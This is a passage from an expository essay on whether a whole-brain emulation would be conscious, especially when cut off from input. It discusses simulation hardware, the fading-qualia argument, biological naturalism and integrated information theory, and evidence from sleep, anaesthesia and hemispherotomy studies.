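The first row uses the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues of 0.3 to 4 million operations a second per mouse neuron. The second uses the Fugaku run, for which Feng and colleagues cite an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 operations a second. The run took 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse time, so each simulated second needed about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 26 billion per neuron. Human neurons differ from mouse neurons in size and number of synapses, so the scaled figures could easily be several times too low, but they suggest that the 2008 estimates were roughly the right size.

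LineShine's theoretical peak is about 2.7 × 10^18 operations a second, above the 2008 figure for spiking neurons. CerebroSim sustained only 2.4 × 10^16, about 1% of the peak of the machines it used. A brain simulation mostly looks up scattered synapses in memory and sends small messages between processors. The messages in this run averaged 357 bytes, while such network links work best with several thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and communication as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing speed.

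CerebroSim has as many neurons as a human brain, but we can't tell from it or the smaller models whether a machine can be conscious. The teams measured speed, firing patterns and behaviour, and a functionalist would have predicted the same results as someone who thinks only living matter has experiences. Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious, after some people online worried that one was being tortured. His evidence is that nobody has uploaded a fly, which removes one reason to think the programs are conscious but doesn't establish that they have no experience.

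### Running a brain model without a body

Some brain models become inactive when their input stops. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that receives no current stays at its resting voltage and never fires, so a network made only of such neurons soon stops firing without sensory input. If Hanna's emulation worked like this, the version of her day without input would be blank, whatever one believes about consciousness.

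Modellers can avoid this by adding background activity. In CerebroSim, each neuron receives its own stream of random pulses, which stand in for influences that the model leaves out. In the earlier example, the firing threshold lay 15 millivolts above rest, so a background that kept the voltage 12 millivolts above rest would let small signals from other neurons make the cell fire. The pulses carry no information about a body or a world, so an input-deprived emulation could include them. The need for input is therefore partly an artefact of simple models. The Fugaku mouse cortex simulation ran in a resting state, although it had no detailed senses.

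Keeping a network active is easier than keeping its activity normal. Feng and colleagues ran their model under normal and epileptic conditions, and in the epileptic version firing became clustered and unstable because excitation and inhibition were no longer balanced. Living brains continually adjust their connections to help keep activity within bounds, but a model with fixed connections has to start with the right balance and maintain it without such adjustments.

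Sensory input also corrects errors. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves round the ring as the fly turns. If a model of this compass makes a random error of about 2 degrees at each turn, the typical error after n turns is 2 × √n degrees, or 60 degrees after 900 turns. A bias of 1 degree in the same direction at each turn would add 900 degrees over the same period, or two and a half full circles. A single look at a landmark could correct both errors. A real fly's compass would also wander with its senses cut off, so random drift doesn't show that an emulation has failed. The steady bias is a fault in the model, and input might have hidden it.

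In a related result for worms, Zanichelli and colleagues report that neural networks trained on recordings could predict a worm's brain activity for only about 20 seconds without information about what the worm was sensing. This is weak evidence that a brain model needs senses, because the predicted activity can be wrong for that worm and still look like a worm's. But it does show that a model running without sensory information soon stops matching the particular animal it came from.

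Most emulation researchers therefore want a body for practical purposes, whether or not experience requires one. Eon's fly already has the structure of a sealed emulation, since its brain, body and food are all in one computer. How accurate the body must be depends on which signals pass between it and the brain. Nobody has to simulate the inside of Hanna's thigh bone if no nerve carries signals from it. Timing matters, and Eon's engineers think their 15-millisecond steps may be too slow for some behaviours. Chemistry matters too, because hormones from the body change how the brain works, and Zanichelli and colleagues count such signals among the inputs an embodied model should receive.

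The boundary between brain and body is hard to place. In June 2026 researchers published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. Local circuits spread through the nervous system control much of the fly's behaviour, and this control is less centralised than many had thought, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If human bodies work at all similarly, engineers who scanned only Hanna's brain would have to build a substitute for her spinal cord, and a generic one might make her movements feel wrong.

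A person with a working brain would probably get used to that, as people get used to new glasses. An emulation could do so only if its synapses changed with experience, and in the fly, mouse and human-scale models they stay fixed. Until modellers can add learning, they have to fit the body to the brain by hand or by training, as Eon's engineers did with their fly.

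## Would an emulation have experiences or only model them?

Suppose engineers overcome these obstacles and build Hanna's emulation, with the cable still in place. It drives the real bus, complains of a headache and, when a passenger asks, insists that it is conscious. Functionalists think it would have experiences. Their opponents think the computer would only calculate what Hanna's brain would have done, as a forecasting computer calculates rain.

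### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for the functionalist answer is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a brake light. Chalmers argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious being, down to a fine enough level of detail, has the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the input.

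Applied to Hanna, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a silicon duplicate of Hanna, with the same functional organisation, has no experiences at all.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn Hanna into that duplicate by replacing her neurons one at a time with chips, each of which responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did.
3. Her behaviour doesn't change along the way, because her functional organisation stays the same.
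4. Her experiences must therefore either vanish at a single step or fade over many steps.
5. If they vanished at a single step, one neuron would make the difference between a full field of experience and none, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If they faded, somebody halfway along would have only faint experiences but would sincerely describe them as vivid.
7. That person would be rational, attentive and wrong about almost everything they were experiencing, which is hard to believe.
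8. So the duplicate probably does have experiences.

Chalmers calls the person halfway along Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink, and complains about the loud noise while experiencing only a distant rumble. Some patients make mistakes this large, such as blind people who insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's.

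The fading argument leaves open whether the duplicate might see blue where Hanna sees red. A second argument, "dancing qualia", addresses this possibility. Suppose the duplicate does see blue, and that the replacement happens in ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Surgeons now take the brain at the earlier of these stages and install the next tenth of the silicon as a backup circuit, with a switch between it and the neurons it duplicates. Each flip of the switch would change the colour Hanna sees in the brake lights ahead. Yet she would notice nothing, because the processes that lead her to notice and remark on things would carry on as before. Chalmers finds this even less believable than the case of Joe.

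Chalmers accepts that fading and dancing qualia are conceivable and argues only that they are very unlikely under the actual laws of nature, so he does not present either argument as a proof.

### Where a critic can refuse

One reply is to deny step 2. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that any chip could do everything a neuron does. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also appear to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties its signalling to its metabolism. If chips can't copy all this, the person's behaviour will change during the replacement, and it would not be puzzling if their experience changed too.

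This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could carry out the surgery, but it doesn't refute the principle, which concerns only systems that do share the brain's organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons and their supporting cells could ever have that organisation. The difficulty is also smaller for software than for surgery, because a program needs only more numbers and more time, which a Turing machine can supply, rather than millions of tiny gas detectors.

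A critic can also accept a sudden jump at step 5. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) warn against assuming that only an abrupt change at a lower level can cause an abrupt change at a higher one. For example, as pressure on the metal lid of a jam jar slowly rises, the lid bends a little, then suddenly pops inwards, although smooth equations describe the metal throughout. This makes a jump in experience less strange than Chalmers suggests. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the pop changes what the lid does, while at every step of Hanna's surgery her neurons and chips go on affecting one another exactly as before.

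Most critics attack steps 6 and 7. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the signal reaching the front of the brain were exactly the same before and after the switch, it wouldn't be absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience. Joe's reports are also hard to trust, because his brain is already half made of the same chips as the all-silicon duplicate, which by hypothesis gives the same reports with no experience behind them. Ned Block, whom Seth cites, thinks the argument begs the question, because if experience depends on the material, it will change as the material does, whatever the patient reports.

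The molecules in everyone's neurons change constantly while the neurons' functions stay the same. Chalmers argues that if experience could change without any change in function, it might be changing in all of us now without our noticing. Most people are confident from introspection that it isn't.

Searle suggested in 1992 that a patient whose neurons were being replaced with chips might notice the change. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could contain this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient was calm, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the thought to the chips.

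### From chips to a program

Even if the argument works, so far it covers only a network of chips wired together like neurons. Hanna's emulation is a program on a general-purpose computer, where one processor may update millions of simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers extends the argument to this case through further small steps. He imagines tiny people doing the work of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records of the parts they look after, until one person does everything using a huge pile of notes. If the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, the same reasoning implies that the experiences survive too. They would belong to the whole system, not to the person doing the work, who plays much the same role as the head of a Turing machine.

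A living brain would not work if part of it were replaced with a circuit that takes a thousand years to simulate a second, so Chalmers would run the replacement experiment on a speeded-up version of the slow system. This leaves a small gap in the argument, because a change of speed alone might alter experience, though there is little reason to think so.

The step from many parts to one processor matters more. It preserves every transition in the simulated brain, but a processor and a memory physically replace billions of components that act directly on one another. Functionalists and proponents of integrated information theory disagree mainly about whether the organisation survives this change.

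### Storms and calculators

Searle also popularised a more direct objection, that there is no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. He based his distrust of programs on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rulebook. The answers look fluent from outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following formal rules, which is all a program does, isn't enough for understanding. He held that conscious states are higher-level properties of the biology of neurons, so water pipes with the same organisation as a brain would have none.

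Seth puts the objection more carefully. Simulating something means describing it as a computation and running that computation. This is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if the thing consists entirely of computation. Simulating a calculation therefore performs the calculation, but simulating a rainstorm produces no water, and simulating digestion breaks down no food. To know whether a simulated brain has experiences, we would first need to know whether consciousness is more like calculation or more like digestion.

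The storm comparison therefore can't settle the matter, because it already assumes that consciousness is like wetness, which a simulation can't produce. A popular reply, that a simulated Hanna would feel wet in simulated rain, has the same fault. Seth answers that she would feel wet only if computation is enough for experience, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Seth's case for tying consciousness to life

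Seth therefore offers positive reasons for putting consciousness on the biological side. His version of the biological view, biological naturalism, allows that some living things may not be conscious. His argument starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its guesses. According to this theory, what a person sees or hears is the brain's current best guess.

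The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart and gut, mainly to regulate the body. A prediction about blood pressure, for example, can work like a thermostat setting, as a target that the body acts to reach. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they come from predictions that serve to keep the organism alive, whereas a view of a street is mostly about where things are.

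The argument then extends this regulation to single cells. A neuron constantly maintains itself as well as passing on signals, and no clear level separates the maintenance from the information processing. Living cells continually rebuild their own material and the membrane around it, a property that biologists call autopoiesis and that computers lack. Seth links metabolism to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory on which both minimise a quantity related to prediction error. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims and exactly what the link amounts to.

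A functionalist can accept much of this. If the regulation of the body shapes human experience, then a good emulation of Hanna needs a simulated heart and gut, which it can have. The disagreement is over whether simulating the body is enough. The emulation may store a figure for glucose, and its neurons may stop firing if the figure falls to zero, but this doesn't damage the computer itself the way a lack of glucose would damage Hanna's cells. Seth would probably consider this difference decisive. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that simulated metabolism is physically unlike the real process, but adds that this alone doesn't show that consciousness needs biology.

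Seth also notes that every known conscious system is alive. But every undisputed example also has an evolved nervous system, so we can't tell from these examples which of these features matters. The argument from prediction explains why human experience has so much to do with the body, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that nothing without a metabolism could have any experience. Seth himself says the case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether."

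### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) also counts against computer programs being conscious, but it gives no special status to life. It starts from experience itself. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), every experience exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a single whole, and has definite limits and a structure. Researchers using IIT look for a physical system whose power to affect itself has the same five properties. In principle, they could measure this power by putting the system into each of its possible states and recording what follows.

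If two switches each copy the other's last position, the pair's present state completely determines its next one. Cutting the wires between them and feeding each switch random signals instead lowers the chance that the pair enters that next state from 1 to 1/4, so the two switches were working as one system. If each switch had copied only its own last position, separating them would have changed nothing, and they would have been two systems.

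In IIT, a quantity called φ_s measures roughly how much causal power over itself a system loses when divided in the least damaging way. If some division does no damage, φ_s is zero and the system as a whole has no experience, even if its parts do. Where several overlapping sets of parts have a φ_s above zero, only the set with the highest value counts, and it is called a complex. The causal structure inside a complex is identical with an experience, and a second quantity, Φ, measures the amount of consciousness.

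The two switches needed nothing from outside. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the structure depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and the surroundings matter only because they can put the system into a particular state. Under IIT, a brain with no input or output can therefore be fully conscious. Its neurons don't even need to be active. Marshall and colleagues explain that IIT predicts silent neurons still contribute to experience if they are able to fire, while disabled neurons do not. Some functionalists also consider what a system would do in other circumstances, such as how a traffic light would respond if someone pressed the button.

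In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and Christof Koch concluded that a computer simulating a human brain, down to the biophysics of its synapses, would not be conscious, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. IIT assesses the computer's transistors and wires and ignores the simulated neurons, because the physical machine is what has causal power. *The Problem with Phi* reports that Tononi and Koch have also said an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious. On IIT, then, Hanna's emulation might be conscious on one kind of hardware and not on another, and unplugging the cable would not by itself make a difference in either case.

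### A computer that matches function but not structure

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this verdict out for a system small enough to calculate. The target has four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off, and fixed rules for how they affect one another. The computer that simulates it has 117 units and the general layout of an ordinary stored-program machine. Marshall and colleagues describe how it works:

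1. Four register units hold the current states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the program, which is a table of the target's rules. Four units have 16 possible states, so the table has to say what follows each of the 16.
3. A selector circuit uses the current state to pick out the right entry in the table.
4. The answer waits in a buffer until a clock lets the four registers take on their new values.

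The computer needs eight updates to simulate each step of the target, and it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely. But the two have quite different causal structures. The target's four units form one complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

The team then had the computer simulate a second target with different rules. This target's causal structure was very different from the first's, but the computer's stayed simple and much the same, because the new rules were only new entries in its table. When the team grouped the computer's units into larger ones, these didn't match the simulated units, and the computer still sent its signals through bottlenecks that kept it from forming a large complex. Marshall and colleagues say the design could grow until it simulated any system,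 without the computer's causal structure becoming less fragmented.

A four-unit target is enough to show that, under IIT, two systems can perform the same function without having the same experience. The result is weaker evidence about brains. Findlay and colleagues write only that a computer could "possibly" simulate a person's neurons without reproducing the person's experience. Marshall and colleagues reach no conclusion about brain-like and quantum hardware, and plan to examine such designs next.

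The result also gives functionalists an argument against IIT. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to criticise the claim that even a flawless brain simulation would lack consciousness. If chips wired like neurons can be conscious and a stored-program computer can't, then at some point in the change from one to the other, Hanna's experiences disappear while she goes on describing them. Supporters of IIT have to accept this, and they do, because they hold that two systems can do the same things but differ in what they experience.

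Another objection to IIT, from Aaronson, is that it assigns large amounts of consciousness to simple, regular grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he compares the theory to a new thermometer that finds boiling water colder than ice, and argues that a measure has to get the clear cases right before anyone trusts it on the others. Supporters can reply that nobody knows whether a grid is a clear case. They point to human evidence such as the cerebellum, which people can lose without losing consciousness even though it has more neurons than the cortex. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modular wiring gives it little integration.

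### Kanai and Ma's four distinctions

In June 2026 two researchers sympathetic to functionalism answered both the storm objection and IIT. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that the word "simulation" covers several relations that people ought to keep apart:

| Relation to Hanna's brain | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's | A programmer labels a stored number "voltage of this neuron" |
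| Implementation | The machine's states follow one another as the brain's would, for every relevant input and disturbance | Changing the number has the same later effects as changing the voltage |
| Realisation | Implementation, by states that are real causal divisions in the machine and not an observer's groupings | The number sits in a stable memory cell that affects what happens next, whatever anyone calls it |
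| Duplication | The same organisation in the same kind of material | A second living brain |

Kanai and Ma illustrate realisation with a system of two binary variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. The output is x. One machine keeps x and y in two physical registers. Another uses a table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs. Both machines always give the same outputs, but if an engineer changes y from 0 to 1 in the first machine, its output changes at the next step, as the rules require. The engineer can't do this with the table because no component of it corresponds to y. The first machine therefore realises the system's inner organisation, while the table only reproduces its behaviour. Kanai and Ma also treat input and output formally, which bears on whether a system without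 any input has enough structure to be a mind.

They argue that if consciousness depends on organisation at all, what matters is whether the emulation realises that organisation. Simulation is too weak a test because anyone can label anything as a simulation of something else, and duplication is too strong because it requires the same material by definition. The storm objection's premise that a simulation isn't a duplicate is true, but it doesn't follow that a simulated brain fails to realise the organisation on which consciousness depends.

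Their main result is conditional. Let K(B) be the inner causal organisation of a brain B, and let Q be some property of its experience. Assume that Q depends only on that organisation, so that Q(B) = F(K(B)) for some rule F that gives the same answer for any two systems with matching organisations. If a machine M realises the brain's organisation, K(M) matches K(B), and therefore

Q(M) = Q(B)

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. They add a version for imperfect copies. If the two organisations differ by less than ε, and small differences in organisation make at most L times as much difference to experience, then the experiences differ by less than L × ε. An emulation accurate only to within the brain's own noise needs this second version and a small L, which nobody has shown. The formal framework covers only systems with finitely many states,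 separate time steps and no randomness, so extending it to a living brain would take more work.

Given this result, anyone who objects only that an emulation is a "simulation" has to say which part of the brain's organisation it is missing. Seth and the supporters of IIT can both do this. Seth's answer is self-maintaining metabolism. Kanai and Ma agree that a digital emulation fails if such metabolism is necessary and no other medium can do the same job.

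Kanai and Ma argue against IIT that treating the computer's hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made by an outside observer, and that some combination of those elements might better capture the machine's own organisation. They also question IIT's rule that only the set and scale with the highest φ_s can be conscious. If a system can be conscious at several scales at once, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own scale even though the hardware looks fragmented at a finer one. This alternative is serious but so far unproven. Marshall and colleagues examined larger units in their small computer and didn't find the target's structure there, and Kanai and Ma have no rule of their own for picking the right scale.

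### What remains to show

Functionalists still have to say which organisation matters and at what level of detail. Brains perform many computations that nobody experiences, and *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that it is unclear why only some levels of processing come with experience. Until somebody explains this, functionalists can't check whether an emulation has copied the right organisation. They also need to show that a stored-program computer realises that organisation. The small register machine makes this plausible for two variables, but Hanna's brain has billions of neurons, and a processor would work through them a few at a time.

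Biological naturalists have to identify a property of living matter that produces experience and explain why a computed version of it wouldn't. It would also help if they could say which living things are conscious, a question Seth sets aside. Supporters of IIT have to justify their choice of units and their rule about the highest value without assuming the theory is true. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that theories should be judged by how well they explain consciousness in humans, where researchers can compare predictions with what people report, and that more sophisticated machines won't resolve the dispute.

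## Do human brains stay conscious when they are cut off?

Illness, sleep, drugs and surgery all cut living brains off from their surroundings to some degree. These cases can't show whether a computer could have experiences. But if Hanna's emulation is conscious while connected to the outside world, they are the closest we have to a test of what disconnecting it would do, since nobody can yet disconnect an emulation and ask it afterwards what it experienced.

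### Patients who cannot respond

Damage to the pons, part of the brainstem, can sever almost all the nerve fibres that carry commands to the muscles. In the resulting condition, called locked-in syndrome, patients can blink and look up and down but can't otherwise move. Nobody doubts that they are conscious, because they can answer questions by blinking. In some patients, the nerve that controls these remaining movements fails too. As Bayne, Seth and Massimini argue in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), there is no good reason to think that these patients then lose consciousness.

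In an interview with Farrow, Massimini imagined a patient who is blind, deaf, numb and paralysed but still communicates by faintly blinking one eye. He asked why the patient's inner life would suddenly disappear if somebody cut the last nerve fibre to the eyelid. The argument is strong for loss of output, because that fibre only carries commands out of the brain, and cutting it leaves everything else working as before. But losing input may change the brain's own activity, and only observation can show how.

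### Patients who lose their senses

People who go blind later in life can still picture things, dream in images and have vivid visual hallucinations, and something similar happens in people who lose their hearing. Surgeons can also make patients see, hear and feel things by directly stimulating the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A brain that has learned to see therefore doesn't need working eyes to have visual experiences.

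Bayne and colleagues know of no patient who lost every sense through cut nerves but could still move. The nearest cases are severe forms of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which inflammation damages the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Paralysis can spread to the eyes and face while many sensory nerves stop working, and the patient may appear brain-dead. Yet MRI scans show an unharmed brain, and the few available scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) show normal waking patterns or slight slowing.

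In the early stages, while they can still communicate, many of these patients describe vivid dreams and intense hallucinations, some of which resemble those of people in sensory deprivation tanks. Patients who recover are often confused and remember little, but some recall having been vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed.

These memories are the closest thing we have to a report from an input-deprived emulation. They show that experience can continue after a person loses nearly all contact with the outside world, though some sensory nerves were still working in these cases. They don't show how often this happens. We can also learn little from them about long isolation, because the cycle of sleep and waking eventually breaks down and the EEG becomes hard to interpret.

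### Waking people up to ask

Most evidence about isolated experience comes from sleep and anaesthesia, where researchers have to distinguish three things. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026), a review of research on the anaesthetic, defines consciousness as any experience, connectedness as experience of the surroundings, and responsiveness as visible behaviour in reaction to them. A dreamer is conscious but neither connected nor responsive. This state is called disconnected consciousness, and it can look just like unconsciousness to an observer.

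During dreams, changes in brain chemistry keep most sensory signals from reaching the cortex and inhibit the neurons that drive the muscles. Some signals still get through. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) describes a 1937 experiment in which the turn of a doorknob woke a sleeper, who reported that "someone had made a noise like a train."

To find out how often sleepers have experiences, researchers wake them and ask. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm* (2013), Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues did this with seven people over 44 nights. A short sound woke each person every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever the stage of sleep, and an interviewer asked what had last been going through their mind. They could report an experience they could describe, an experience whose content they had forgotten, or no experience. Stucky later averaged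 the results of 69 similar studies from 2000 to 2024. The table gives both sets of results for N2, the middle stage of non-REM sleep, for N3, the deepest stage, and for REM sleep, which has rapid eye movements and an EEG much like that of waking.

| Sleep stage | Could describe an experience (Siclari and colleagues) | Could describe an experience (Stucky) | Had forgotten the content (Stucky) | Reported nothing (Stucky) |
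|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 42% | 53.2% | 22% | 35.9% |
| N3 | 23% | 50.8% | 28.9% | 21.1% |
| REM | 82% | 83.4% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

Stucky's figures don't add up to 100 because only 22 of the 69 studies recorded the last two answers separately.

The two sources agree about REM sleep but not about deep sleep, and the rate of unconsciousness depends heavily on how researchers treat the forgotten experiences. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives rates of unconsciousness of 58% for N2 and 77% for N3. These rates equal 100% minus Siclari and colleagues' 42% and 23%, so the paper appears to count people who said they had been experiencing something as unconscious.

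*The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a critical commentary on the method, points out that a sleeper who reports no dream may have forgotten it. Stucky found good evidence that this happens. People woken by an experimenter calling their name described an experience about 10 percentage points more often than people woken by an alarm, but only in non-REM sleep. How people are woken can't change whether they were dreaming beforehand, so it must affect whether they remember the dream.

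The opposite worry is that people make up their dreams as they wake. The DREAM database, which combines 2,643 awakenings with EEG recordings of the preceding sleep, gives some reason to doubt this. According to *A dream EEG and mentation database*, features of these recordings can predict whether a person will report an experience, in both REM and non-REM sleep. However, Stucky describes an experiment in which a separate team of analysts did no better than chance at this prediction.

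### Anaesthesia

Interviews after surgery suggest that experience under anaesthesia is uncommon. Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa (2024), in *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, followed 300 adults in Oman for a month after general anaesthesia. One patient (0.3%) remembered being aware during the operation, and 7.6% reported dreams.

Later interviews miss whatever patients forget, so researchers also use the isolated forearm technique, which works while the operation is going on:

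1. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff round one upper arm to stop blood from flowing into the forearm.
2. The patient then receives a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the rest of the body but can't reach that forearm.
3. The anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze a hand, and watches for a response.

The ketamine review cites a meta-analysis of 22 such studies with 1,131 patients. About 35% responded at some point, although results varied widely between studies. Other estimates range from 5% just after a breathing tube is inserted (*General Anesthesia*) to about 44% (*Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*). All these rates are far above the 0.3% of patients in Oman who remembered being aware.

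A squeeze on command is evidence of connected consciousness, since the patient has to hear the request. But *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* calls for caution in interpreting this, because patients in these studies never spontaneously move the free hand to alert anyone, as a fully aware person would. If the patient doesn't squeeze, they may be dreaming or may have no experience at all. The technique can't distinguish between the two, so the evidence for disconnected consciousness under anaesthesia still comes from patients' later reports.

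Those reports are clearest for ketamine. At some doses, ketamine blocks signals from the surroundings and the body well enough that surgeons can operate. The ketamine review describes a study in which every participant given ketamine reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to the room, while nobody given propofol or xenon, two other anaesthetics, reported any. All three drugs cut people off from the world, so whether they had experiences probably depended on what each drug did inside the brain.

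The contrast between the drugs isn't always so sharp. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* notes that people report experiences from other kinds of drug-induced unresponsiveness. These experiences are mostly brief, pleasant scenes or thoughts without a story, much like those of non-REM sleep early in the night.

### Islands of awareness

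We know what sleepers and ketamine patients experienced because they can wake up or recover and tell us. Bayne and colleagues define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that is not shaped by signals from the world or the body and cannot be expressed through movement. Nobody could wake or question one. An input-deprived emulation would be an island of awareness for as long as the run lasted, but the brain model in a sealed emulation would not.

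Bayne and colleagues discuss three places where such islands might already exist or soon could.

**Brains outside the body.** In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues connected pig brains to a system called BrainEx up to four hours after the animals had died. It supplied oxygen and nutrients for several hours and restored circulation and many cell functions, including some spontaneous synaptic activity. The EEG stayed flat, but the system's fluid contained a substance that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment couldn't show whether organised activity would have returned without it. Earlier work on chilled guinea pig brains used no such substance, and electrical signals still passed through chains of several synapses.

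**Organoids** are pieces of tissue, grown from stem cells, that resemble parts of a developing brain. Some produce complex brain waves similar to those of premature babies. However, they have never had contact with the world, and may need a history of such contact to become conscious. Seth told Farrow in 2020 that organoids were unlikely to have experiences in their current state.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting all the links between a diseased half of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. The disconnected half stays in the skull, keeps its blood supply, and can survive for years.

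Massimini thinks discovering an island of awareness would challenge functionalism, which he describes as the view that brains compute on sensory input to produce behaviour. It would be evidence against functionalists who require actual input and output, but little evidence against those who, like Chalmers, also count how a brain would respond if it received signals.

### Ten children with an isolated hemisphere

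Hemispherotomy, the operation that disconnects the diseased hemisphere, offers the best chance of testing in people whether a cut-off part of the brain can stay conscious. Children usually recover well enough to walk, talk and go to school using the other hemisphere, but their behaviour doesn't reveal the state of the isolated one. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2025) was the first study to compare the disconnected hemisphere's EEG in awake patients before and after surgery.

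The researchers selected ten patients at a Milan hospital who were 2 to 11 years old at their first EEG. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had one EEG in the year before surgery and another 7 to 35 months after it, both recorded with 19 electrodes while the child rested awake. The researchers removed all epileptic discharges, which left at least three minutes of clean signal per recording. For comparison, they used EEGs of 44 healthy children, recorded while they were awake and then in deep sleep during a daytime nap.

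They measured the strength of slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, and a quantity called the spectral exponent. The power P of an EEG generally falls as the frequency f rises, roughly as

P(f) = C × f^β

where C is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if β is −3, to an eighth. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, as activity shifts towards slow waves. Under ketamine it stays close to its waking value.

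After surgery, slow waves grew stronger and the exponent became more negative over the isolated cortex in all ten children. Neither changed significantly on the connected side, where the exponent remained in the waking range. On the isolated side, the exponent lay between the healthy children's averages for N2 and N3 sleep. In nine children it was outside the healthy children's waking range, and in the tenth it was lower than all but one of the waking values. While the children were awake, their isolated cortex was in something like deep sleep, and had been for months or years.

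The isolated cortex's activity only partly resembled sleep. It produced no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Its slow waves were also smaller and longer than those of normal sleep.

The connected hemisphere serves as a control. It also lost its links with the other hemisphere, but it kept those with the thalamus and brainstem, and its activity didn't slow down. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the slowing was the loss of signals from below the cortex. The surgery removed both sensory signals and the signals that keep the cortex aroused. The Guillain–Barré patients had lost most of their senses, but their brainstems were still connected to their cortex, and their EEGs stayed close to normal waking. The loss of arousal signals therefore seems the likelier cause.

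Colombo and colleagues describe the isolated cortex as consistent with "absent or reduced" awareness. During slow waves, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness needs. In studies of non-REM sleep, people tend to report no experience when slow waves dominate without faster activity or spindles, and the isolated cortex shows a similar pattern of activity.

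The researchers warn against treating this as proof. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious while their brains show strong slow waves, and so can some people in deep sleep or under sedation. Scalp electrodes may also miss small areas that behave differently. All ten children had malformed or injured tissue in the affected hemisphere, and that hemisphere's exponent was already a little low before the operation.

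Stucky's review gives a more general reason to doubt that slow waves suppress experience. N3 sleep has more slow waves than N2, yet people woken from the two stages reported experiences about equally often. But Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people reported no experience after about 70% of awakenings from N3. Until sleep researchers resolve this, slow waves are some, but not strong, evidence against an island of awareness in these children.

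### Brain scans of isolated hemispheres

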